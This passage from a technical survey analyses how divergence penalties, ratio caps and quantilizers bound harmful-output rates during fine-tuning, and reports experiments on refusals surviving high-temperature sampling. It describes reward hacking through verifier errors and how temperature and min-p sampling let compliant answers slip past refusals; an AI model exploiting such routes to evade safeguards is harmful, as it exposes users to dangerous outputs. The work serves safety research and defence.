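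KL is still useful for judging a policy that already exists. The table ranks limits that a developer sets in advance, without knowing how the policy will change within them. Once the policy can be measured, every divergence gives a valid ceiling on harm, and the developer can use the lowest. Suppose the only change is that the probability of one obscure, harmless answer has risen from one in a million to one in a thousand. The largest density ratio is 1,000, which allows harm to rise from 0.01 per cent to 10 per cent. Chi-squared is about 1 and allows 1 per cent, while reverse KL is 0.006 nats and allows only 0.26 per cent. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) likewise treats the infinite-order bound as much cruder than the one from a well-chosen finite order.

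### Keeping a safeguard from vanishing

The same reduction to two outcomes shows how well each limit keeps refusal common, with "refusal or not" in place of "harm or not".

Mass-covering penalties seem well suited to keeping harmful outputs rare. Forward KL is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to an answer the reference can give, so no finite limit on it lets refusals disappear. Under reverse KL they can disappear. If the reference refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests, a policy can stop refusing altogether within a limit of $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats. The table shows the lowest refusal probability that each limit guarantees.

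| Budget | Floor under reverse KL | Floor under forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 64% | 35% |
| 2 nats | 42% | 13% |
| 4 nats | 7% | 1.7% |
| 5 nats | 0% | 0.6% |
| 10 nats | 0% | 0.004% |

The forward-KL floor never reaches zero, but it falls roughly exponentially with the budget. For a safeguard this common it is the lower of the two floors until both are down to about 1 per cent. A model that refuses 0.6 per cent of harmful requests has kept its safeguard only in a technical sense. (For comparison, a ratio cap of $e$ keeps refusals at 97 per cent or more, and a chi-squared of 1 keeps them at 89.)

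Forward KL is more useful for safeguards that the reference model uses only some of the time. Suppose an assistant asks for confirmation before 10 per cent of its actions. It could stop asking completely under a reverse KL limit of 0.105 nats, a chi-squared limit of 0.11 or a ratio cap of 1.11, all of which are small. Under a forward KL limit of 0.105 nats, it must still ask before at least 1.6 per cent of its actions. That is much less than 10 per cent, but it leaves some of the behaviour for later training to build on.

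Preserving safeguards and keeping harmful answers rare therefore require different limits. *The Choice of Divergence* recommended a forward-KL penalty because it keeps old answers from disappearing. The arithmetic supports that reason, but the same penalty does very little to stop a new harmful answer from becoming more likely. A ratio limit in both directions would do both. If no answer may become more than $C$ times as likely or less than $1/C$ times as likely, the probability of harm stays below $C\varepsilon$ and a safeguard with probability $s$ stays above $s/C$. However, this limit also prevents training from eliminating any bad answer.

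### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the ratio cap to AI safety in 2015 by proposing the quantilizer as an alternative to systems that maximise expected utility. She was worried that the utility function such a system maximises might leave out something the operators care about. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely each one is. A $q$-quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the probability, rescales it to 1, and draws an action at random from the result. No action therefore becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the base distribution.

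MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states that a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of acting from the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. This guarantee holds for any non-negative cost, including costs nobody thought to write down. For example, if the base distribution rarely produces plans that reduce cancer rates by giving people another fatal illness, a quantilizer is unlikely to choose such a plan, even if a carelessly written utility function scores it highly.

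*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) explains why no limit weaker than a cap on the ratio of the policy's probability to the base's, for every action, is enough. If a policy makes some action far more likely than the base does, an adversary could place all the hidden harm on that action, and the policy's expected harm would be many times the base's. Under the cap, the policy with the highest expected utility is a quantilizer, which gives the best actions the full permitted ratio and all others zero probability.

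Best-of-N sampling has a similar cap. It returns one of its N draws, so no answer becomes more than N times as likely as it is in a single draw.

The cap limits how much more likely a harmful output can become, but it does not preserve existing safeguards such as refusal. In the running example (refusal 0.90, harmless partial help 0.08, harmful answer 0.02), suppose the utility function ranks refusal last. A 0.1-quantilizer then draws only from the other two answers, because together they make up exactly the top tenth. It gives harmless help 80 per cent of the time, gives the harmful answer 20 per cent of the time, and never refuses. Harm has risen tenfold, the most the cap allows, so the guarantee holds but provides little protection when the starting rate is 2 per cent.

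Carey adds a similar condition. The guarantee covers hidden losses, but a quantilizer may also discard actions with very good hidden effects. If hidden effects can be unboundedly good as well as bad, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. If hidden losses have a known ceiling, ordinary optimisation may work as well as quantilizing. Carey thought experiments were still needed to settle whether important real tasks fall between these cases. The forum's reference entry, *Quantilization*, still describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

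Taylor also showed that quantilizers behave poorly over repeated decisions. If a system picks from the better half of its options ten times in a row, each choice is at most twice as likely as under the base model, but the whole sequence can be $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely.

### Caps at every step

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, turn the ratio cap into a training method for robots and face the same compounding. They start with a base policy that is already fairly safe and run it many times to get an upper bound, $\varepsilon_{\text{base}}$, on the probability that an episode breaks a safety rule. They then train a faster policy, but at every step project its action distribution back into the region where no action is more than $\alpha$ times as likely as under the base. Over an episode of at most $T$ steps,

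$$\varepsilon_{\text{task}} \le \varepsilon_{\text{base}}\,\alpha^T$$

The proof needs no model of the environment, as long as the environment stays the same. Unlike most safety evaluations, it also gives the bound before anyone trains the new policy.

In their test, a simulated vehicle had to reach a goal within 21 steps without entering a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the base policy gave $\varepsilon_{\text{base}} = 0.009$. The guarantee weakened quickly as $\alpha$ rose. At $\alpha = 1.12$ it allowed a violation rate of 10 per cent, while episodes were only 2.1 per cent shorter, and by about $\alpha = 1.25$ it no longer ruled out any violation rate. The measured behaviour was far better. Upper bounds on the violation rate, estimated from 1,000 test runs, stayed near 2.5 per cent over that whole range, and for a policy trained under the projection they were still near 2.5 per cent at $\alpha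 = 100$. A policy trained without regard for the hazard and projected only afterwards did much worse at high $\alpha$, and at $\alpha = 100$ its average path crossed the hazard.

A cap of 1.01 on each token's ratio compounds to a cap of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens, so a useful guarantee for a language model has to cap the ratio of the whole answer.

Two details of the method bear on whether broadening is the safe direction. The action distributions are bell curves, and a bell curve as wide as the base or wider has unlimited density ratios somewhere in its tails, unless it is identical to the base. Any finite cap therefore forces the new policy to be narrower than the base. For this class of policies, a strict safety guarantee permits sharpening and rules out broadening. (A distribution over a finite list of answers can broaden under a cap, as the first table of the running example did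 with a largest ratio of 5.)

Cloete and colleagues also remark that a more exploratory base policy, with a wider bell curve, makes the guarantee more informative. By their formula, moving the average action by half a unit needs a cap of at least 1.76 if the base has a standard deviation of 1, but only 1.31 if it has a standard deviation of 2. Over 21 steps, the first cap multiplies the violation bound by about 150,000 and the second by about 270. The wider base helps because it tries more actions during testing, which produces evidence about actions that a narrow policy would rarely take. But the wider base has to pass its own safety test, and wide exploration makes that harder.

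### A limit on size, not on direction

Worst cases assume that all the drift goes towards harm, but drift under a KL penalty may tend to be less harmful than that. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) examines whether the penalty itself would make it so. The paper studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as tests for a computer program, gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The check sometimes accepts a wrong answer, which the paper calls a hack.

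Under idealised training that starts at the reference, the reward gained has to pay for the KL penalty. If the initial pass rate is $a_0$ and the penalty has weight $\beta$, reverse KL can never exceed $(1-a_0)/\beta$. Pinsker's inequality, a general limit on how far KL lets the probability of any event move, then gives

$$\left|\,P_\pi(\text{hack}) - P_{\text{ref}}(\text{hack})\,\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{2}}$$

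This bound is weaker than the calculation for rare harm above because it does not depend on how rare the event was initially. At 0.01 nats it allows a rise of 7 percentage points, whereas the exact limit for a starting rate of 0.01 per cent is a rise of about 0.4 points. With the common setting $\beta = 0.001$ and an initial pass rate of one half, the first step allows 500 nats, and at that distance neither formula rules out any rate of harmful outputs.

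The deeper problem is that the bound is symmetric, which tighter numbers wouldn't change. Moya and colleagues show why by relabelling the answers that pass the check, so that every correct one counts as a hack and every hack counts as correct. The rewards, the reference policy and the penalty stay the same, so training makes exactly the same updates. An update that makes hacks less likely under one labelling therefore makes correct answers less likely under the other. So a penalty computed only from the policy, the reference and the check can't guarantee fewer hacks without fewer correct answers. That guarantee needs outside information about which answers are right, for instance from audits. The proof still doesn't rule out a KL penalty helping on a particular task.

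Staying close to the reference model can also preserve errors. Moya and colleagues give an example with a related penalty, which keeps the relative probability of two answers near its value under the reference model. If the current model already favours the correct answer over a hack more strongly than the reference model did, the penalty makes the hack more likely. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes a similar problem with KL penalties. If the reference model gives bad outputs any probability, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty does too, and reducing that probability further lowers the policy's combined score.

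### The rate at the start

Every bound in this section is relative to $\varepsilon$. Even with no drift, harm stays at the reference's rate, so limiting drift from a model that was never safe guarantees very little. Wachi and colleagues note that, with filtered answers, limiting drift restrains the later amplification of harmful answers but can't remove the ones the filter has already let through.

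The base model's rate of harmful outputs must also be known, and measuring a rare event takes many samples. If $N$ independent samples contain no harmful outputs, the rule that Cloete and colleagues use gives a confidence of $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$ that the true rate is at most $\varepsilon$. Establishing a limit of 0.01 per cent with 99 per cent confidence takes about 46,000 harmless samples. With only 1,000, the upper limit at the same confidence is 0.46 per cent. A chi-squared budget of 1 then allows a harmful output rate of 7 per cent after drift, compared with 1 per cent if the base rate were known to be 0.01 per cent.

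*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* proposes a method that takes less compute. The method steers the model's internal activations to create a similar but less safe version, samples harmful answers from that version, and uses density ratios to estimate how likely the original model is to give them. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for harmful continuations directly and add up their probabilities. This gives a proven lower bound on the probability of harmful output, which can show that a reference model is too dangerous to build on, but the limits discussed here need an upper bound.

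Nazeri and colleagues also show that the rate of harmful answers depends on the sampling temperature. Using the same model and prompt, they found no harmful answers in their samples at temperature 0.7 and four in those at temperature 1.0. If a developer measures the harm rate at 0.7 but measures drift from the model's unscaled probabilities, which correspond to temperature 1.0, the two measurements refer to different distributions.

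The choice of prompts matters in the same way. A model can have an average harm rate of 0.01 per cent over a million test prompts and still answer 100 of them harmfully every time. For those prompts $\varepsilon$ is 1, so a bound computed from the average does not apply to users who send mostly prompts like them.

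## What does the choice of divergence do in preference training?

The previous section covered hard limits on how far a model may diverge from the base model. Most training methods instead subtract a penalty, $\beta$ times a divergence, from the expected reward, so the model can keep drifting as long as the added reward exceeds the added penalty. How common a harmful answer becomes then depends on which divergence is used, on $\beta$, and on how much reward the answer mistakenly receives.

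### The best policy under any f-divergence

For a fixed prompt, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

while the probabilities add up to 1. Write $u$ for the density ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Giving an answer slightly more probability earns $r(y)$ per unit and costs $\beta f'(u)$, where $f'$ is the slope of $f$. At the optimum, no transfer of probability from one answer to another can improve the total, so this net gain must be the same for every answer that keeps some probability. Call the shared value $\lambda$. Then $r(y) - \beta f'(u) = \lambda$, and solving for the policy gives

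$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

The constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) derives the formula for divergences whose slope has an inverse and is undefined at $u = 0$. Both KLs qualify because their slopes fall without limit as $u$ approaches 0, which keeps every answer's probability above zero. The slope of chi-squared is finite at $u = 0$, so the formula can give a negative probability for a badly rewarded answer, in which case the optimal probability is zero.

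| Divergence | $f(u)$ | Density ratio at the optimum | Sensitivity to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $u\log u$ | $e^{r/\beta}/Z$ | $1$ |
| Forward KL | $-\log u$ | $\beta/(\lambda-r)$ | $u$ |
| Chi-squared | $(u-1)^2/2$ | $1+(r-\lambda)/\beta$, or 0 if that is negative | $1/u$ |

The last column gives the proportional rise in an answer's probability for a small increase in its reward, measured in units of $\beta$, with $\lambda$ held fixed. Under reverse KL, this rise is the same for every answer. Under forward KL, it equals the density ratio, so it is ten times as large for an answer that has become ten times as likely as for one whose probability hasn't changed. Under chi-squared, it is a tenth as large.

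This sensitivity also appears in the theory of how quickly training can learn from human comparisons. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that keeps collecting comparisons as it trains. It proves that the model's total shortfall from the best policy grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, for every divergence in the class it considers. The divergence affects the bound through a constant, the largest sensitivity any answer reaches. That constant is 1 for reverse KL, at least 1 for forward KL, and below 1 for a mixture of reverse KL and chi-squared. In simulations with ten possible answers and no language model, the mixture also came closer to the best policy than reverse KL did. The theorem concerns errors in an estimated reward, which can include an inflated reward for a harmful answer, but it does not address harm itself.

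### When a harmful answer earns too much reward

Suppose the reward model in the running example mistakenly gives the harmful answer a reward of $4\beta$, and gives the other two answers 0.

Reverse KL multiplies the harmful answer's weight by $e^4$, or about 55. This raises its weight from 0.02 to 1.09, against 0.98 for the other answers, and rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives it a probability of 53 per cent. Under forward KL, the probabilities add up to 1 only when $\lambda = 4.026\beta$, just above the harmful answer's reward of $4\beta$. Dividing $\beta$ by this small gap makes the answer 38 times as likely. Under chi-squared, $\lambda$ is the average reward under the reference policy, $0.08\beta$, and the harmful answer becomes $1 + 4 - 0.08 = 4.92$ times as likely.

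| Answer | Reference | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90% | 43% | 22% | 83% |
| Harmless partial help | 8% | 4% | 2% | 7% |
| Harmful answer | 2% | 53% | 76% | 10% |

The same $\beta$ limits drift more under some divergences than others. Chi-squared here has a factor of one half, which gives it the same curvature as the two KLs at $u = 1$, so all three penalise very small drifts about equally. Without the half, as in the earlier sections, harm would reach 6 per cent.

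Rescaling $\beta$ can't remove the differences, though, because the curves have different shapes. The next table varies the size of the mistake.

| Reward for the harmful answer | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 5% | 14% | 4% |
| $2\beta$ | 13% | 52% | 6% |
| $4\beta$ | 53% | 76% | 10% |
| $10\beta$ | 99.8% | 90% | 22% |
| $50\beta$ | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Forward KL is the worst of the three for small and moderate mistakes and the best for very large ones, where it still leaves the other answers 2 per cent of the probability. Under chi-squared, harm rises linearly with the size of the mistake until, at $50\beta$, refusal is eliminated. This is the previous section's trade-off between keeping harm rare and preserving a safeguard, but here the reward determines which side matters.

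The harmful answer's starting probability matters even more. If it starts at 0.01 per cent and earns $4\beta$, it rises to 0.5 per cent under reverse KL, 0.05 per cent under chi-squared and 75 per cent under forward KL. For any reward advantage $R$ larger than $\beta$, the harmful share under forward KL approaches $1-\beta/R$ as the starting probability shrinks, so making harm rarer in the reference model gives almost no protection. Under chi-squared, no answer can become more than $1+R/\beta$ times as likely, where $R$ is now the gap between the highest and lowest rewards, so chi-squared behaves like a ratio cap as long as the rewards stay within known limits.

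These are ideal optima. A real training run can reinforce the harmful answer only after sampling it, which may take a long time if the answer's probability is one in 10,000.

### What experiments with other divergences measured

The first researchers to vary the divergence mostly wanted more diverse text. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) introduced f-DPG, which measures the divergence between the model and a training target instead of between the model and the reference policy. The trainer first defines the target, for example the original model's distribution restricted to texts that contain a certain word. The model then generates texts, and each text receives a pseudo-reward that depends on how its probability under the current model compares with its probability under the target.

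Go and colleagues tested four divergences on thirteen tasks, mostly with a GPT-2 model of 117 million parameters. The tasks included writing with positive sentiment, balancing male and female pronouns, summarising news without inventing names, and producing code that compiles. Reverse KL to the target gave high scores on the desired feature but low diversity, while forward KL to the target gave low scores and high diversity. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, gave a good balance of score and diversity throughout. On the sentiment task, this ordering held for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

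Two results complicate the usual account of which divergences cover a target's modes. On the tasks that required a particular word, models trained on forward KL to the target ended with a higher forward KL than models trained on the other divergences, probably because the forward KL pseudo-rewards were so noisy. When the target had the same architecture as the model being trained, and could therefore be matched exactly, the model trained on reverse KL lost entropy early but then recovered and covered the rest of the target.

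Of these tasks, social bias was the closest to safety. A classifier scored how favourably the model wrote about different religious groups. Before training, the score for Muslims was 0.677 times the score for Christians, and training raised this ratio to 0.801 on average.

Wang and colleagues put the divergence back between the model and the reference policy. Their method, f-DPO, extends DPO by running the formula above in reverse. If a policy is optimal, its density ratios reveal the rewards, up to a constant:

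$$r(y) = \beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right) + \text{const}$$

The constant cancels when the method compares a preferred answer with a rejected one, so it can train directly on pairs. With forward KL, the slope is $-1/u$, and an answer's implied reward can rise by at most $\beta$ above its starting value, however likely the answer becomes. To widen the gap any further, training has to push the rejected answer down. (DPO of every kind can lower both answers in a pair, which raises the separate question of where the lost probability goes.)

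The experiment used Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, trained on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. Accuracy here means agreement with those preferences, and guessing would score about 50 per cent. Jensen–Shannon and an α-divergence, which is defined to lie between forward and reverse KL, both gave results between those of the two KLs.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Share of distinct word pairs |
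|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

The forward-KL model produced the most varied outputs, but its accuracy was only a little better than guessing, so part of its diversity may come from having learned less. A fairer comparison would tune each penalty so that the models reach the same accuracy, then compare their diversity.

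Jensen–Shannon divergence looks attractive in both studies because it reduces accuracy only slightly and adds some variety. The running example shows why this is little evidence of safety. In the form that Wang and colleagues use, the divergence can never exceed 1.39, so the penalty for always giving the harmful answer is less than $1.39\beta$, while the reward is $4\beta$. Harm reaches 98 per cent, more than under either KL divergence.

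Wang and colleagues also looked at calibration. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, where 0 is perfect. They prove that a small divergence between two models limits how far apart their calibration errors can be. For KL the limit is, roughly,

$$2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

The theorem's bound allows calibration error to change by 0.28 at a drift of 0.01 nats. From 0.125 nats it allows any change, because the error can't exceed 1, so the theorem is reassuring only for very small drifts. In the experiments, calibration error grew during training under all the divergences, and a larger $\beta$ slowed the growth. This supports the idea that less drift protects calibration, whichever divergence is used to measure it.

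The third method, *f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), treats preference training as matching a target, the ideal policy $\pi^*$, and lets the trainer choose the divergence. *f-PO* swaps the usual names of the two KLs. In the usual terms, it shows that ordinary DPO minimises the forward KL to the target, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\pi)$, and that a later method, EXO, minimises the reverse KL. The best results came from an α-divergence intermediate between the two KLs. On the helpful half of the Anthropic data, GPT-4 preferred this version's replies to the starting model's 80.5 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for EXO and 58 per cent for DPO.

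The gains were smaller on larger benchmarks. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, f-PO won 45.3 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following, against 44.7 for SimPO, the best earlier method. This version of f-PO used SimPO's scoring rule, which drops the reference policy, so the best-performing "divergence" method had no term that kept the model near its starting point.

None of the three studies measured the harmful-response rate. Wang and colleagues cite AI misuse as a reason for their work, and their training data contain harmless replies, but agreeing with people about which of two replies is better is not the same as refusing a dangerous request.

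### A mass-covering penalty can still collapse

GX-Chen and colleagues showed that a forward-KL penalty often fails to keep a model's outputs diverse, despite what the diversity results might suggest. Under common settings the training target itself is collapsed, so a better optimiser would only reach it more reliably.

One common setting is weak regularisation, such as the $\beta = 0.001$ in the earlier example of two equally likely answers whose rewards differ by 0.1. Forward KL is far gentler there than reverse KL, because it divides by the reward gap instead of putting it in an exponent, but the better answer still ends up with 99.5 per cent. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a general version. If the best strategy beats every other by at least $\Delta$ in reward, then under a forward-KL penalty all the others together keep at most

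$$\frac{\beta\,(1-\nu)}{\Delta}$$

where $\nu$ is the best strategy's probability under the reference. With the figures above, the losers can never share more than 1 per cent.

In the other setting, several answers have the same reward, which is typical when an automatic check marks each answer right or wrong. GX-Chen and colleagues show that two such answers keep the relative probability they had under the reference policy, whatever the value of $\beta$. If one correct solution starts out a thousand times as likely as another, it stays that way and gains nearly all the probability that wrong answers lose. The same holds for every divergence in the family, because in the general formula the density ratio depends only on the answer's reward.

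The same reasoning applies to harmful answers. Suppose the reward in the running example punishes refusal heavily and scores the other two answers equally, because the reward model doesn't distinguish between them. With a weak penalty, refusal almost disappears under any of the divergences. Harmless help and the harmful answer keep their original ratio of four to one, so the harmful answer's share rises to about 20 per cent, as it did with the 0.1-quantilizer. Changing the divergence makes almost no difference to this kind of mistake.

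In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got more varied solutions with a forward-KL penalty. This result is compatible with the analysis by GX-Chen and colleagues, which describes the ideal end point of training. If no sample contains a good answer, a finite training run may lose that answer even though the ideal policy would keep it. A penalty that keeps training the model on the reference model's answers can bring it back.

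GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the rewards. Under reverse KL, two answers are equally likely after training if they have the same value of $r(y) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks a good answer that has high probability under the reference model and raises the rewards of other good answers until this sum is the same for all of them. In tests on language models and on models that design molecules, MARA improved both quality and diversity, and it worked with either KL penalty where the penalty alone had failed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, which a KL penalty can only counteract. Its method divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that rare outcomes earn more.

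Both remedies rely heavily on the reward being right. If MARA treated harmless help and the harmful answer as equally good, it would make them equally likely. The policy would be broader, but the share of harmful answers would approach 50 per cent instead of 20.

### Charging more for losses than for gains

The divergences discussed so far are all standard ones. In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) build a skewed divergence for training models to reason. They had noticed that recent RL methods without a KL penalty make models better at math but also more overconfident and more likely to invent facts. The usual reverse-KL penalty prevents much of the overconfidence and invention, but it also limits reasoning because it heavily penalizes any token to which the reference model assigned a low probability.

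Their replacement, a skewed reverse KL, compares the model with a blend of itself and the reference:

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi\,\Vert\,\alpha\pi + (1-\alpha)\pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

The penalty compares each of the trained model's next-token distributions with a blend of that distribution and the reference's, in which the trained model has weight $\alpha = 0.8$. When a token becomes much more likely, the blend rises with it, so the slope of the penalty can't exceed $\log(1/\alpha)$, or 0.22. Under ordinary reverse KL, the slope grows without limit. When a token becomes less likely, the reference's share keeps the blend above zero, so the slope still falls without limit as the token's probability approaches zero. Making a token ten times as likely as it is under the reference changes the slope by 0.02, compared with 2.3 under reverse KL. Making it a hundred times less likely changes the slope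 by 2.3, compared with 4.6.

Contrary to the common intuition, the penalty allows sharpening, in which probability builds up on tokens that keep earning rewards. It mainly discourages the removal of tokens that the reference model would have used.

The pretrained models Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B were trained on mathematics problems and then tested on other abilities. TruthfulQA contains questions that tempt people into false answers, and SelfAware includes questions that have no answer. These are the results for the 3B model with GRPO.

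| | Mathematics | TruthfulQA | SelfAware | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.410 | 0.489 | 0.372 | 0.102 |
| No penalty | 0.610 | 0.350 | 0.249 | 0.210 |
| Reverse KL | 0.510 | 0.480 | 0.351 | 0.125 |
| Skewed reverse KL | 0.600 | 0.465 | 0.355 | 0.132 |

With the skewed penalty, the model kept nearly all the gain in mathematics and nearly all its truthfulness and calibration. The pattern was similar for two other RL algorithms and for the 7B model, whose calibration error fell slightly, from 0.089 to 0.086, under GRPO with the skewed penalty. Entropy fell close to zero without a penalty and stayed highest under reverse KL. With the skewed penalty it settled in between, so the model sharpened considerably without losing much calibration.

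Another of their experiments separates the two directions more clearly. They trained one copy of the 3B model only on its correct answers and another only on its wrong ones, both without a penalty. The first copy grew overconfident, and its calibration error rose from 0.102 to 0.19. The second grew less certain, even about answers it had right, and its error rose further, to 0.242. It also scored lower on TruthfulQA, at 0.31 compared with 0.379. Li and colleagues attribute this to a crude training signal. A wrong answer contains many sound steps, and punishing every token in it weakens the model's grammar, coherence and factual knowledge as well as discouraging the mistake.

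However, the skewed penalty is poorly suited to keeping harmful answers rare, because it is lenient when a rare answer becomes more likely. It also protects against lowering probabilities less than its unlimited slope suggests. The slope becomes steep only when little probability is left to lose, and the total penalty can never exceed 0.22 nats per token. Applied to whole answers in the running example, with $\alpha = 0.8$, the penalty for eliminating refusal would be 0.20 nats, compared with 2.3 under reverse KL. If the harmful answer again received a reward of $4\beta$ by mistake, its probability would reach 99.8 per cent. Li and colleagues didn't test harmful requests, and their pretrained starting models had no trained refusals to lose.

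## Do refusals survive when outputs are made more random?

The simplest way to test whether broadening a model's outputs weakens refusals is to raise the sampling temperature of a safety-trained chat model without changing its weights. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, did this with seven open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families.

Each model first responded to 2,650 prompts using greedy decoding (temperature zero), which always picks the most likely next token. A model should refuse 1,300 of them and answer the other 1,350. Three automatic classifiers voted on whether each reply was a refusal. The models then responded to every prompt ten times at each of three temperatures, and the researchers counted how many of the greedy refusals were still coherent refusals.

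At temperature 2, an average of 91.9 per cent of refusals survived. The lowest figure was 84.0 per cent, for Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak, and the highest was 97.9 per cent, for Gemma-4-12B on JailbreakBench. These figures are for a single attempt, but a user who asks ten times needs only one reply that isn't a refusal. The table therefore shows the share of refused prompts for which at least one of ten samples was a coherent non-refusal.

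| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

Some refusals fail even at temperature 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. The failures are also concentrated on certain prompts. At temperature 2, 6.2 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's samples for harmful prompts it had refused were coherent non-refusals. About 25 per cent of these prompts produced at least one such response in ten tries, compared with the roughly 47 per cent expected if every prompt carried the same risk.

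Flattening can also turn compliant answers into refusals, but a test that follows only the prompts refused under greedy decoding can't detect this. Counting refusals across all the harmful prompts is fairer. By that measure, the refusal rate still fell between greedy decoding and temperature 2 in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and test set, by at most 9.6 percentage points. The formula for flattening predicts a fall for models that mostly refuse.

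### What takes the place of a refusal

A model that stops refusing does not always give a harmful answer, since some of the greedy refusals were mistaken responses to harmless prompts. Howard and colleagues report both outcomes for one small group, 31 refusals that open with an offer of help. Of 310 samples for those prompts at temperature 2, 104 were coherent non-refusals and 31 were harmful. For prompts that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, only 0.7 to 1.4 per cent of samples at temperature 2 were harmful, depending on the model.

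For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers also sorted the replies to harmful prompts that it had refused greedily.

| Reply | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a standard opening | 72.5% | 47.3% |
| Refusal with a softer stock phrase | 12.9% | 23.1% |
| Acknowledgement, then a refusal | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| Refusal in other words | 6.5% | 18.5% |
| Coherent non-refusal | 4.3% | 6.2% |
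| Gibberish or unclear | 0.1% | 1.2% |

Standard refusals fell by 25 points, but 22 of those points went to other kinds of refusal because the model had many ways to decline. A monitor that checked only for the standard refusal openings would have greatly overestimated the drop in refusals.

### Readable text at high temperature

High temperature used to give crude protection against misuse by making the text incoherent. With Llama-3.1-8B's default setting, top-p at 0.9 with no other limit on the candidate tokens, an automatic detector in a pilot run flagged 70.5 per cent of replies as gibberish at temperature 1.5 and 99.97 per cent at temperature 2. Howard and colleagues therefore ran Llama with p-less sampling, a newer truncation rule that adapts to how spread out the distribution is, and its text stayed coherent. The other six models kept their default settings, which limit the choice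 to 20 or 64 tokens at each step.

Min-p, another of the newer rules, still keeps out gibberish at higher temperatures but can let through the fluent opening of a compliant answer, so readable text isn't necessarily safe. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) defines the rule's cutoff as a fixed fraction of the most likely token's probability. Suppose that fraction is 0.1, a refusal opening has probability 0.90 and a compliant opening has 0.05. At temperature 1 the cutoff is 0.09, so the compliant opening can't occur. At temperature 2 the compliant opening is about 24 per cent as likely as the refusal, up from about 6 per cent. If the sampler applies the temperature before the cutoff, the compliant opening passes and takes about 19 per cent of the probability the two share.

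*Min-k Sampling* (2026) argues that a good truncation rule should block only noise from the tail and let temperature add variety among plausible tokens. That variety is dangerous for refusals because it can lead the model to sample a compliant opening instead. With a rule such as top-nσ, whose candidate list doesn't depend on temperature, a compliant opening excluded at temperature 1 would stay excluded at temperature 2. The rule wouldn't help if the compliant opening was already on the list.

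Attackers have used sampling settings to get past the safeguards of open models, so the effect of randomness on refusals matters for deliberate misuse as well as for people who want livelier fiction.

### Deciding whether to refuse before sampling

Refusal-gated decoding uses greedy decoding, which involves no randomness, to determine whether the model refuses. The system starts a greedy answer and compares it with a list of that model's refusal openings. As soon as the text stops matching, the system discards it and samples a new answer from the original prompt at the high temperature. If the text keeps matching, the system completes the greedy answer and returns it. A few tokens are usually enough because refusals begin so similarly. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals to harmful JailbreakBench prompts, 87 began with the same apology.

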